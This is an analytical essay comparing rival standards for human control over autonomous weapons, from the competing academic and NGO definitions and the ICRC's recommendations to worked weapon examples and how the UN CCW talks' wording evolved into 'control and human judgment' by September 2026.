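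Human Rights Watch and IHRC defined "meaningful human control" as control over the selection and engagement of targets in individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". The person in control decides when to use force, knows how the weapon reaches its decisions, and can intervene if it malfunctions or is hacked. The two groups preferred "control" to "judgment" because they thought it was more likely to give people the power to reverse a machine's decision. They also concluded that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee meaningful human control.

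Their reasons were partly moral. They argued that people feel the weight of killing and can be moved to hold back, whereas a machine cannot understand the value of the life it ends. They also doubted that software could read the tone of voice or body language that shows whether somebody is surrendering. Finally, they argued that a commander who cannot prevent or punish a robot's actions will usually escape criminal liability for them. They said a duty of control would close this gap, because prosecutors could charge a commander for using a weapon without meaningful control even if the weapon did nothing unlawful.

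To show that the idea was not new, they collected precedents. A 1907 Hague convention forbade unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines bans mines that victims set off but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control, so adding a tripwire can make a legal Claymore mine illegal. They also cited the International Court of Justice, which held in the *Nicaragua* case of 1986 that the United States would be responsible for abuses by the contra rebels only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred.

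The mine treaties are the most useful of these precedents because they distinguish between uses of a weapon by whether a person triggers it. The *Nicaragua* test concerns a state's responsibility for armed groups. The court used control to decide who was liable and did not order anyone to exercise it. The test still gives some reason to look at particular operations, because general support for the rebels was not enough to make the state liable.

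### Tracking and tracing

Two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, offered a more abstract account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They drew on the view, from the debate on free will, that people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have ordinary causes. One theory of this type explains responsibility through "guidance control", the control people exercise over their everyday actions. They extended this theory to actions people carry out through autonomous systems, and identified two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

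Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a commander wants to destroy ammunition trucks, but not if an ambulance is next to them. A weapon that detects the ambulance and breaks off the attack tracks the commander's reasons, but one that recognizes only the shape of the trucks and fires anyway does not, even if the commander launched it personally.

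Under the *tracing* condition, it must always be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. That person must have done more than press a switch, since the philosophers doubted that people have meaningful control if they cannot understand what the system can do. Suppose a weapon mistakes tractors for armored vehicles. If the commander knew about the flaw from training and sent the weapon over farmland, an investigation can trace the strike to the commander. If the engineers assumed the weapon would operate only in deserts, and nobody told the commander, there may be no one who both understood the danger and could have acted on it.

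Under these conditions, human control does not require constant intervention, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that high levels of autonomy could and should go together with it. The Air Force's collision-avoidance system fits tracking well because it acts on the pilot's own reasons. Keeping to a programmed boundary shows only that a weapon follows instructions, whereas tracking requires it to respond to the reasons behind them. The two conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a weapon that met both might still fall short of meaningful human control.

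### Three roles for people

Amoroso and Tamburrini, an Italian lawyer and philosopher, complained that the requirement was still "little more than an empty box". In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), they worked backward from the objections to autonomous weapons to three roles that people would have to fill to answer them. As a fail-safe actor, a person stops a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. As an accountability attractor, a person is involved enough in the decision for the law to assign responsibility. As a moral agent, a person makes the decisions that affect other people's lives, bodies and property.

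They then asked how much control each situation needs, using a scale adapted from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the targets and initiates any attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects targets and a person must approve them before the attack.
4. A program selects and engages targets while a person supervises and can abort.
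5. A program selects and engages targets within its mission, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions through if-then rules about the mission, its location and how the system works. Level 3 might be enough for targets that people had already chosen during planning, because the operator would only have to check that nothing relevant had changed. It would also be the minimum for a robot sentry in a place without civilians, such as the Korean demilitarized zone, so that somebody could notice a soldier trying to surrender. Swarming, machine learning and long searches would be reasons for concern.

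An advantage of this scheme is that a weapon stays at the top two levels of control unless it falls under an exception. But governments would have to agree on each exception, in a forum where they have struggled to agree on a single phrase. Amoroso and Tamburrini also wanted operators to be able to understand a system's data and get an explanation of its choices, but they admitted that engineers could not yet provide this for the more advanced weapons that rely on deep neural networks.

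### Where the definitions conflict

All these definitions exclude the man with the light bulb, but they would not necessarily approve the same weapons.

| Definition | Does each attack need its own human decision? | Does a supervised defensive gun already in service pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Yes | Left open, with a call for clear limits on target indicators and context |
| Roff and Moyes | Yes, at the tactical level | Left open |
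| Horowitz and Scharre | No, an informed decision to use the weapon can cover several engagements | Yes |
| Human Rights Watch and IHRC | Yes | Not discussed |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Not by the two conditions themselves | Depends on tracking and tracing |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Yes by default | Yes, if states agree on an exception |

The dispute over individual attacks depends heavily on how much area and time a single attack can cover. If a one-hour search of a ten-kilometer square is one attack, the commander could meet Article 36's demand for a positive action by launching the weapon. If each truck the weapon finds is a separate attack, the commander has made one decision where the law required several. Roff and Moyes favored the narrower definition, but they conceded that the law does not settle how far apart the targets of one attack may be or how long it may last.

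Scholars disagree about whether human control at the planning stage is enough. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Roorda holds that NATO's existing targeting procedures preserve control if commanders plan properly and choose suitable weapons. Peter Asaro insists on a "near-time decision" by an operator to initiate each attack. Advisers to the Dutch government took a position like Roorda's in 2015, placing control at the planning stage. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this works for targets that planners have already located, but not for a munition that circles in search of targets while conditions on the ground change. Their view seems better, because a plan can only take account of what the planners know.

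A related dispute is over how much of this control can come from engineers in advance. All sides accept that design matters, and Roff and Moyes doubted that commanders could control a badly designed weapon in battle. Israel's delegates went further at the Geneva talks in 2014, arguing that a requirement of meaningful human control is unnecessary because human judgment is already present in the design, testing and deployment of weapons. The two Delft philosophers partly agree with this position, since they state their conditions as design requirements and the person to whom an outcome is traced could in principle be a designer.

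How far this relaxes the standard depends on what machines can do. The tracking condition would allow a weapon to act alone in a city only if the weapon responded to facts such as a surrender, or the presence of a school bus that makes the expected harm excessive. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic think this is close to impossible for software. If they are right, weapons will fail the condition in most places where civilians live, and the philosophers' account will lead to much the same conclusion there as the campaigners' account. If they are wrong, the two accounts will lead to very different conclusions, because the campaigners would still object on moral grounds.

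Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with supervised defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft, and argued that any definition of meaningful human control that ruled these out would be impractical. They said that people control such systems by setting the rules of engagement, deciding to activate them and switching them off when the context changes, without pressing a button for each target. The stricter 2014 standards would probably rule out many of these systems, since a supervisor has little time to deliberate about a missile seconds from impact.

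Amoroso and Tamburrini treated exclusively defensive systems as a possible exception at level 4, which achieved the practical result Horowitz and Scharre wanted. Article 36 was warier. In 2013 it noted the argument that an operator can lawfully use a ship's gun if they understand it and limit where and for how long its sensors work. But it worried that without a clear account of those limits, accepting each system would make the next easier to accept.

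Long service is weak evidence that people are in control of a weapon. Horowitz and Scharre themselves cite the Patriot's 2003 shoot-downs of two friendly aircraft as a real example of a failure for which perhaps no human is responsible. Yet the Patriot is one of the air-defense weapons whose general acceptance is supposed to show what meaningful control looks like. Governments may instead tolerate weaker control over these weapons because the targets are usually machines and the alternative is to let the missile hit.

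### The Red Cross position

The ICRC is often grouped with the supporters of meaningful human control, but its own wording is different. It did use the adjective in a 2015 statement, quoted by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, which urged states to agree on a framework for what makes human control "meaningful or adequate". By 2019 its usual terms were "human control" and "human judgement", as in a working paper for the Geneva talks (ICRC, 2019). That paper compared autonomous weapons with industrial robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars, and pointed out that civilian industries set stringent standards for supervision, deactivation and predictability when such machines could endanger people.

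On May 12, 2021, the organization published a formal position, which its president, Peter Maurer, presented to diplomats. It made three recommendations for new binding rules, which would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapons and limit all others. The recommendations do not contain the phrase "meaningful human control".

The ICRC would prohibit *unpredictable* autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain because of how the weapons are designed or used. Since the ban covers use as well as design, even a fairly simple weapon might fall under it if somebody released it in the wrong place. All autonomous weapons are unpredictable to some degree because, as the ICRC stresses, the user does not know the specific target. The word "sufficiently" therefore has to separate ordinary uncertainty about which radar the weapon will hit from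 uncertainty about what kind of thing it will hit. A weapon whose software revised its own target profile during a mission would plausibly be prohibited.

The ICRC would also prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people. ICRC (2022) gives two grounds: ethical considerations "to safeguard humanity", and the protection of civilians and of combatants who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture). The ban would apply even if a manufacturer showed that its sentry gun makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. A sentry gun that needs a person's approval before each shot would remain legal, because it would not be autonomous under the ICRC's definition. Amoroso and Tamburrini's level 3 leads to the same result for this weapon.

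All remaining autonomous weapons would be legal within a combination of limits, which the ICRC (2021) grouped under four headings:

- *Targets*, for example only objects that are military objectives by nature, which would allow tanks but not commandeered utility trucks.
- *Duration, geographical scope and scale of use*, including to enable human judgment and control "in relation to a specific attack".
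- *Situations of use*, for example only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- *Human-machine interaction*, in particular effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation.

The ICRC's "specific attack" is close to Article 36's "individual attacks", so both organizations focus on the individual attack. Article 36 made control the requirement and left others to work out which limits it implies. The ICRC made the limits the requirement and gave control as one of the reasons for limiting area and time. A reviewer can more easily check whether a weapon shuts down after an hour than whether somebody controlled it meaningfully, but the ICRC did not propose a number of hours or square kilometers. Words such as "effective" and "timely" also leave room for argument.

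The British campaign group Article 36, in *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, praised both the call for new law and the combination of prohibitions with regulation. Scharre told Defense One (2021) that many states were likely to follow the ICRC's lead, and called its approach nuanced because it drew on the views of both the advocacy groups and the US government. If the recommendations gained support, he expected debate to shift to what counts as "unpredictable" and what kinds of human-machine interaction the rules require.

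The ICRC has kept this position since then and made parts of it firmer. In 2021 it recommended limits on situations of use, "such as" confining these weapons to places without civilians. Restating its recommendations in March 2026, the ICRC (2026) wrote that a new instrument "must" restrict the situations of use, "namely" by confining the weapons to situations where civilians and civilian objects are not present. Taken literally, the newer text would bar even a well-supervised weapon that fires only at tanks from any inhabited town.

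## Would the two standards allow different weapons?

Supporters of the two phrases would probably agree about many weapons now in service. They would disagree mainly about weapons that search a wide area for their own targets. The table below applies the rival standards to four weapons, assuming the US military wanted to use them all. It gives each weapon's category under Directive 3000.09 and whether three senior officials would have to approve it. It then applies Article 36's conditions (adequate information, a positive human action and accountability for each attack) and the ICRC's limits on targets, area, time, setting and supervision. Neither organization licenses weapons, so the last two columns are inferences from their publications.

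| Weapon | US category | Senior review | Article 36's conditions | ICRC's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun defending a crewed ship from missiles | Operator-supervised autonomous | No | Pass if the crew switches it on for a particular threat; doubtful if it stays on for days | Pass at sea; doubtful in a busy port |
| Harpy hunting enemy radars | Autonomous | Yes | Pass only if the crew knows the search area well | Pass only for a short search away from civilians, if somebody can call it off |
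| Drone finishing its dive on a target its pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | No | Pass | Limits do not apply |
| Drone searching a set area for vehicles to attack | Autonomous | Yes | Fail for a large area; possible pass for a small one under observation | Fail near civilians, or if ordinary trucks match the target profile |

The directive would not prohibit any of the four weapons. The senior officials could approve or refuse the Harpy and the searching drone.

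### The pilot's drone and the ship's gun

The easiest case is a drone that finishes its dive after losing its data link. Tan describes earlier versions of AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a flying munition, that could keep pursuing a selected target after the link failed. Operators flew them until the final dive. The directive still counts such a weapon as semi-autonomous. It meets Article 36's conditions because the operator has seen the target, started the attack and can answer for it. The ICRC would not count it as autonomous, so the ICRC's limits do not apply. Once the link fails, nobody can call the drone back if a civilian runs into view in the last seconds, but the same is true of an artillery shell.

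The Phalanx is harder to classify. It falls within the directive's defensive exemptions, but whether it meets Article 36's conditions depends on how the crew uses it. An officer who switches the gun to automatic when radar shows a missile approaching has taken a positive action, with information about that threat. If the crew leaves the gun on automatic for a week in a crowded strait, their one positive action may come days before an unexpected object sets it off. Roff and Moyes would also require a new order before each attack, so the crew might need one for a second wave of missiles an hour after the first.

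The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a campaign group, takes a stricter view in its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. It argues that a system that attacks unless a person vetoes it undermines legal presumptions that protect civilians. It also argues that operators under time pressure suppress their doubts and look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and cites the Patriot's shoot-downs of two friendly aircraft, which killed three people. The danger is real for a system that engages aircraft at long range, but it seems smaller for a short-range gun that fires at objects flying toward the ship at missile speed, since very few civilian objects do that.

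At sea the gun fits the ICRC's limits fairly well, because the missiles it targets are military by nature, the defended area is small and a crew supervises. The ICRC's 2026 wording confines autonomous weapons to places without civilians, so the crew would seem to have to switch the gun off in port. A navy would probably object, because a moored ship is an easy target. The directive contains no such limit and leaves the question to the law of war and the rules of engagement.

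### Weapons that look for their own targets

The Harpy dates from the early 1990s, and Tan considers it "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. It seeks out enemy air defenses rather than defending a base or a ship, so it would not be exempt from the senior review. It would have a good chance of approval, because the United States cited weapons that respond only to military signals as a favorable example in its 2018 paper. The Harpy's target type would also satisfy the ICRC, since air-defense radars are military by nature. But a crew that launches a Harpy without knowing where the radar is cannot know what is near it. That matters little over an uninhabited stretch of front, where all the standards could accept the weapon. Using it over a city would break the ICRC's limit on setting and probably fail Article 36's condition on information, while the directive would leave the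 decision to the commander under the law of war.

Vehicles are worse targets for an autonomous search because armies and civilians drive similar ones. The V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, may be an example. According to Tan, Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous munition, and it can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets where jamming has cut off radio control. The senior review's check on risks to non-targets might stop such a weapon, but the directive does not rule out any target profile, even "any truck". Tan reads the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorize fully autonomous offensive weapons. That may be current practice, which the Pentagon has not confirmed, but the text allows officials to approve such a weapon.

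A weapon can also cross the line between the pilot's drone and the searching drone during a mission. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm against a formation of tanks that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The original formation was a "specific target group", so the swarm began as a semi-autonomous weapon. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt the tanks one by one. Article 36's conditions raise nearly the same problem, because somebody has to decide whether the hunt is still part of the attack the commander ordered.

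Whether a weapon needs review can also depend on what its owners intend. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that according to Tan can carry out the whole mission cycle by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to strike. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously. A drone that could attack alone would therefore seem to be exempt if its users never intended it to do so. Article 36 and the ICRC would reach a similar result, as long as the operator's decision was real.

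### A small search and a large one

All the figures in this example are invented for illustration. A commander can launch the same vehicle-hunting munition to search 1 square kilometer for ten minutes or 100 square kilometers for two hours. Neither area contains any civilian trucks at launch. Trucks that resemble the target enter each square kilometer about once every ten hours, and the munition checks every one and mistakes one in twenty for a military vehicle. The expected number of mistaken matches is then:

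0.1 arrivals per square kilometer per hour × area × time × 0.05

| | 1 km² for ten minutes | 100 km² for two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian trucks expected to arrive | 0.017 (1 in 60) | 20 |
| Expected mistaken matches | 0.0008 (1 in 1,200) | 1 |
| How far a truck at 30 km/h can drive before the search ends | 5 km | 60 km |

The large search covers 100 times the area for 12 times as long, so the expected number of mistaken matches is 1,200 times as high. If the trucks arrive independently, the chance of at least one mistaken match in the two hours is about 63 percent, unless the munition strikes something else first.

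Before ordering the small search, the commander may have viewed the whole square through a drone's camera and seen three armored vehicles in an empty field. The munition will almost certainly hit one of those three or nothing. Before the large search, the commander knows only the type of object that will trigger a strike. Any footage taken at launch is nearly useless by the end of the second hour, because a truck that was 60 kilometers away could have arrived.

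Better software would reduce the number of mistaken matches, but the commander still would not know who is standing next to a genuine tank when the munition finds it. The expected number of mistakes also depends on traffic as well as the size of the search. In a desert with a hundredth of the traffic, the large search would produce only 0.01 expected mistakes, about 12 times as many as the small search on the busier land.

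Both searches satisfy the directive's clause on time and area, because the commander chose the limits. They could still be treated differently under other clauses. A commander who expects twenty civilian trucks would struggle to show the "appropriate care" and compliance with the law of war that the directive requires. If officials had approved the munition only for small searches, the large one might also need a new review, but the U.S. Department of Defense does not specify whether a larger area alone would require one.

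Article 36's conditions would plausibly allow the small search, because the commander has recent information about the place and takes a positive action while that information still holds. They would probably rule out the large search, which has the wide area and long duration that Roff and Moyes warned about. The ICRC's limits would also allow the small search if the munition targeted only tanks and similar equipment, nobody lived in the square and somebody could stop it in time. They would rule out the large one, because the commander expects civilians to be there.

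The standards are less helpful between these extremes. A weapon searching 10 square kilometers for half an hour would encounter an average of 0.5 civilian trucks and make a mistaken match about once in every 40 launches. None of the three texts makes clear whether that is acceptable.

### Roff's case that the phrases mean the same thing

Heather Roff has argued that "appropriate human judgment" and "meaningful human control" amount to the same thing. She knows both sides well, having written the 2016 framework with Moyes and then served as an expert on the project that produced the Pentagon's AI principles. She compared the phrases in a December 2016 paper for Geneva delegates and again in *Magnifying human confusion*, a post for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (CERL) that she wrote after a conference in Vienna on regulating autonomous weapons.

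Roff starts from the premise that persons, not weapons, bear the legal duties of distinction and proportionality. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* assigns the duties this way, and supporters of meaningful human control also rely on this. Roff then turns to US military doctrine, which already divides control into two kinds. Positive control ensures that forces carry out authorized instructions, and negative control prevents unauthorized use. Commanders may also delegate some of their tasks to others. In Roff's view, the real dispute is over which tasks a commander may delegate to a machine.

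Control in this sense consists of processes and rules. Like Horowitz and Scharre, Roff pointed out that nobody physically controls a weapon after releasing it. She thought it illogical to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate autonomous weapon merely because a human fired the mortar. She described a hypothetical combat aircraft that flies to set coordinates, assesses threats with its own computers, fires a missile at one of the threats and flies home. She concluded that this aircraft could satisfy both standards, though it might not.

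The two sides do explain their standards similarly. Human Rights Watch (2016) quotes Article 36 as defining control in terms of "when, where and how weapons are used", what they are used against and what effects they have. The 2018 American paper uses almost the same words to describe the parameters that people set.

But the Pentagon has not accepted some of the consequences of Roff's 2016 paper. According to Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016), she argued that requiring commanders to make the legal judgments themselves seriously limits where and how they can deploy autonomous weapons. She considered systems that can learn unacceptable, because commanders would have great difficulty knowing their likely effects. The directive requires testers to analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior", but it does not prohibit weapons that learn.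 Roff makes a good case that the Pentagon *could* read its own phrase as strictly as she reads the law, but she does not establish that it does.

Her imaginary aircraft has a similar problem. If it met a second enemy after its first shot, the 2016 framework she wrote with Moyes would require a human order before a separate attack. The directive has no such rule, so an aircraft that fired again within the intended time and area could comply.

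### Four possible differences

The directive's main sentence concerns the design of weapons, while Article 36's conditions concern what people do in an attack. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article on a military education site, argues that human input in earlier phases cannot substitute for control in use, and that weapons may need to operate at human speed. Taken literally, a rule about human speed would exclude the Phalanx. But the directive also covers use. The combatant commanders, who direct US operations, must use autonomous weapons in line with their design, testing and approval. They must get senior review before putting an exempt weapon to a use that requires it, so a commander could not set a defensive gun to target people merely because it was able to.

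The choice between "judgment" and "control" matters less than the arguments about it suggest. Article 36 told delegates in its *Opening statement on autonomous weapons to CCW expert meeting, April 2016* (2016) that there could be "little reasonable dispute" that weapons require human control, and it appealed to what human judgment itself implies. The two standards could give different results if a commander judged well at launch but then could not act on new information, such as a ceasefire that began while a Harpy was in the air. The directive does not require that operators be able to reach a munition in flight. Article 36's three conditions of 2013 did not include a power of recall either, and Roff and Moyes accepted that another machine could intervene. By contrast, the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic clearly want people to be able to stop the weapon.

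The answer depends more on how much force a single judgment may cover. Article 36 and members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) wanted control over each attack, whereas the American standard refers only to "the use of force". According to CERL, Moyes focused on the attack to limit where and when weapons could operate, for instance with a geofence, a boundary that the weapon may not cross.

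This makes little difference for a munition that destroys itself, because it can strike only once. It matters much more for a swarm of fifty munitions, or for a drone that carries several missiles and searches for targets all day. One decision at launch could cover every strike under the directive, but many of those strikes would need separate human decisions under Article 36's conditions. Roff added that the level of analysis matters less when lawyers review a new weapon, because they ask whether forces can use it lawfully at all.

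The two sides also disagree about who decides how much human involvement is enough. In the United States, Pentagon officials decide, mostly in private. Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that Article 36 wants a legal requirement under international law. In its 2016 statement, Article 36 argued that states created the CCW partly because they realized that national reviews would not be enough and they needed a forum to restrict weapons collectively.

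This last disagreement could arise under either phrase. In its paper on weapon reviews, Article 36 itself described a possible international obligation for "'meaningful' or 'appropriate'" control. A treaty could require appropriate human judgment and set up a body to interpret the requirement, or a defense ministry could adopt meaningful human control as internal policy and interpret it alone.

### Which weapons depend on the wording

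Both standards would allow the drone whose pilot picks the target, and they differ little on the Phalanx at sea. Both could also allow a Harpy that searches a small, uninhabited area for a short time. They give different answers when the person who launches the weapon can foresee much less, as with the two-hour hunt for vehicles or a swarm that carries out many separate strikes on one order. Supporters of meaningful human control would prohibit or tightly restrict these uses. Under the American phrase, officials could refuse them but would not be required to.

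Neither phrase settles whether to allow autonomous weapons that target people. A brief search for enemy soldiers in a small, closely observed area might meet Article 36's three conditions, and senior officials in Washington could approve it. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* would prohibit the same search under a separate rule, regardless of the area's size or how well the commander knew it.

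## How did the wording change in the UN talks from 2013 to September 2026?

In September 2026, the expert group in Geneva adopted a report that calls for "control and human judgment". This wording takes a noun from each rival phrase but leaves out both adjectives, "meaningful" and "appropriate". The table lists the main steps that led to it. None of the documents in the table is legally binding, but some had the consent of every state present, while others were only the chair's drafts.

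| Date | Document | Phrase for the human role | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | Article 36's paper on British policy | "meaningful human control" | Campaign proposal |
| 2016 | Advice of the informal expert meeting | "appropriate human involvement" | Recommendation to the parties |
| 2019 | Guiding Principles | human responsibility "must be retained" | Endorsed by the parties, not binding |
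| May 2023 | Expert group's report | "control" is "needed to uphold compliance" | Adopted by consensus, not binding |
| July 2024 | Rolling text | "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" | Chair's draft |
| December 2025 | Rolling text | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Chair's draft |
| July 2026 | Draft final report | "human judgement and control" | Chair's draft |
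| September 2026 | Final report | "control and human judgment" | Adopted by consensus, not binding |

### From control to responsibility

In November 2013, seven months after Article 36 published its phrase, the parties to the convention agreed to hold expert meetings on what the UN calls "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). At the informal meetings of 2014, 2015 and 2016, delegates exchanged views and the chair wrote them up, so nobody had to agree on a text. "Meaningful human control" came up from the start. Some delegations thought the idea could be useful, others wanted to study it further, and Israel considered it unnecessary.

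The first wording with some official standing came in 2016, when the experts advised the parties to look further at "appropriate human involvement with regard to lethal force". The phrase used the American adjective, "appropriate", and avoided both disputed nouns, "control" and "judgment".

The formal expert group, which began work in 2017, drew up ten principles in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019. The parties endorsed the full set that November. Three of the Guiding Principles deal with the human role:

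- Human responsibility for decisions on using weapons "must be retained", because accountability cannot pass to machines.
- Human-machine interaction, which "may take various forms" and may occur at various stages of a weapon's life cycle, should ensure that its use complies with international law.
- States must ensure accountability, including by operating such weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control".

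The first principle covers who is responsible for an attack. A commander who sends a munition to hunt vehicles across 100 square kilometers for two hours remains responsible for whatever it hits, so the principle gives no reason to cancel the launch. The word "control" appears only in the third principle, in the ordinary military phrase "command and control", which refers to commanders' authority over their forces.

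The second principle, which the group added in 2019, comes closest to a rule about conduct, but it sets no minimum. States agreed only that the "quality and extent" of human-machine interaction should depend on factors such as the operational context and the characteristics of the weapon as a whole. This is nearly the position the United States had taken in its 2018 working paper. The paper's opponents could accept it too, since they also believed that a gun at sea and a drone over a city need different treatment. Delegates were still arguing about almost the same list of factors in September 2026.

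The group also agreed in its 2019 report that human judgment is "essential" for lawful use. States therefore endorsed judgment, at least in general terms, well before they endorsed control.

### "Control" returns without "human"

The next review conference, in December 2021, renewed the group's mandate, and the *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) records two one-week sessions, in March and July. In May 2023 the group adopted firmer language, agreeing that control over these weapons "is needed to uphold compliance" with international law. In that sentence, the group did not specify whose control is needed or what it consists of.

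The 2023 report did list some practical steps. According to the digital-policy observatory Digital Watch, in *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), states should limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration and scope of its operations, and should train its operators adequately. States must not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with international law. The idea that people exercise judgment by constraining a weapon beforehand also appears in an undated chair's summary. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, the group considered, as a possible basis for consensus, that a human operator or commander "exercises judgement over the operational context", including through constraints on the weapon.

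These steps resemble the limits the ICRC recommended in 2021, but the 2023 report left each state to decide how narrow its own limits should be.

### The rolling text and the compromise phrase

At the end of 2023 the parties gave the group three years to formulate elements of a possible instrument. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked states' proposals into the rolling text. He later said, in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that the draft helped delegations move from "political positioning" to legal, military and technological questions.

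In the version of July 26, 2024, the chair used the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" in his description of the weapons themselves. The description covered weapons that need only "nominal human input after activation", on the ground that they operate without the required involvement and judgment. A weapon would stay in this category even if an operator approved every strike by reflex.

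Article 36 welcomed this in its *Comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) as a safeguard against loopholes and bad-faith interpretations. It added that states must not permit any weapon that lacks "meaningful human control", and put the chair's phrase in parentheses as an equivalent. Article 36 had coined the term but, as in 2014, was willing to accept a substitute if the content was right.

Within a few months, "control" had replaced "involvement". Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarizes a version dated November 8, 2024, which described human control and judgment as essential and would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement".

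The final form of the compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", gave each side something:

- The campaigners and the states that sided with them kept the word "control", which the United States had resisted since at least 2018.
- The United States and like-minded states kept "judgement", and the principle that the necessary degree of human involvement varies.
- "Appropriate" survived with a qualifier, so that the context, rather than an official's opinion, is supposed to determine what is enough.
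- "Meaningful" disappeared.

The last of these changes was a substantial loss for the campaigners. "Meaningful" was there to exclude trivial kinds of control, whereas "context-appropriate" means that the requirement varies but sets no minimum. States that wanted "human control" had also compromised by accepting "judgment" alongside "control", a pairing that a Norwegian delegate later called "already a major concession". By September 2026 the loss of "meaningful" was conspicuous enough that two organizations held an event beside the talks with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title, as listed by UNODA.

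Delegates agreed on the phrase well before they agreed on what it meant. The chair circulated a background paper about it, which appears in *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025), published by Reaching Critical Will. Reaching Critical Will is the disarmament program of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), which campaigns for binding rules. On May 28, 2025, the chair held an online consultation and asked delegates and campaigners about the phrase's meaning, according to Varella (2025) in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Delegates debated the meaning again that September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. In the same week, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Supporters then submitted a working paper to the CCW (2025) that noted "growing convergence" around the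 concept.

The wording did converge, but the shared phrase was convenient because a government that wanted a person to approve each attack and one that wanted a commander to set the limits before launch could both endorse it.

### What the drafts lost before the final session

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the chair moved the phrase from Box II to Box III in the version of December 18, 2025. Box II covers existing international humanitarian law, and Box III covers obligations specific to autonomous weapons. Campaigners could now present human control as a distinct duty, but governments that accept only existing law also had a new reason to object to it.

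The December draft also dropped the prohibition. Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), pointed out that the draft contained positive obligations about judgment and control but did not make clear that a weapon without them would be banned. It asked for an explicit prohibition but cared less about the name, writing that "the characterization is more important than the specific term". It also objected to the removal of a sentence requiring the effects of these weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them.

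Other parts of the December text were fairly strict. The expert group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) included limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. Under it, states were also to refrain from manufacturing or acquiring weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except in small numbers for training and developing countermeasures. It restricted the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, one of the limits the ICRC had suggested.

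The dispute over "control" reopened in March 2026 when, according to WILPF, the US delegation refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The proposal closely resembles the Pentagon's AI principle that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Many delegations rejected the US wording as too weak to protect civilians. "Good faith" describes the commander's state of mind, and a commander can be sincere and careful while knowing very little about what a weapon will find.

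On July 7 the chair circulated a draft of the group's final report. Its main clause on the human role required "human judgement and control", without the earlier qualifier "context-appropriate". The draft instead stated that this requirement did not necessarily mean constant direct human control.

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called this draft a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations. It urged states to preserve the draft, especially the prohibition on using weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and the requirements on predictability and explanation, which had returned to the text since December. But the draft no longer restricted targets to objects that are military by nature, and it did not ban targeting people. The ICRC considered that these two omissions "significantly undermine" the elements, and proposed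 wording for both.

When the final session began, Human Rights Watch (2026) similarly urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form, and singled out the paragraph on the human role as one to keep.

### How "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment"

At the final session, from August 31 to September 4, the most contested paragraphs were the four on the applicable law, the human role, the relevant context and the practical measures. The chair displayed a new version of these that changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the debate in a speech-recognition transcript, so some quotations may be slightly inexact.

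Israel and the United Kingdom backed the new order and recalled that they had argued for something like it before. Japan also supported it, and Singapore thought it was a step in the right direction. Greece and Canada preferred the old order but could accept the new one, as could Denmark, which had earlier supported the old order. Norway was "very skeptical" and reported that Ireland and Portugal were too. Pakistan, China and African states wanted to go back to the old order. China and Norway ended up on the same side, so the division did not follow the usual one between states that want a treaty and states that don't.

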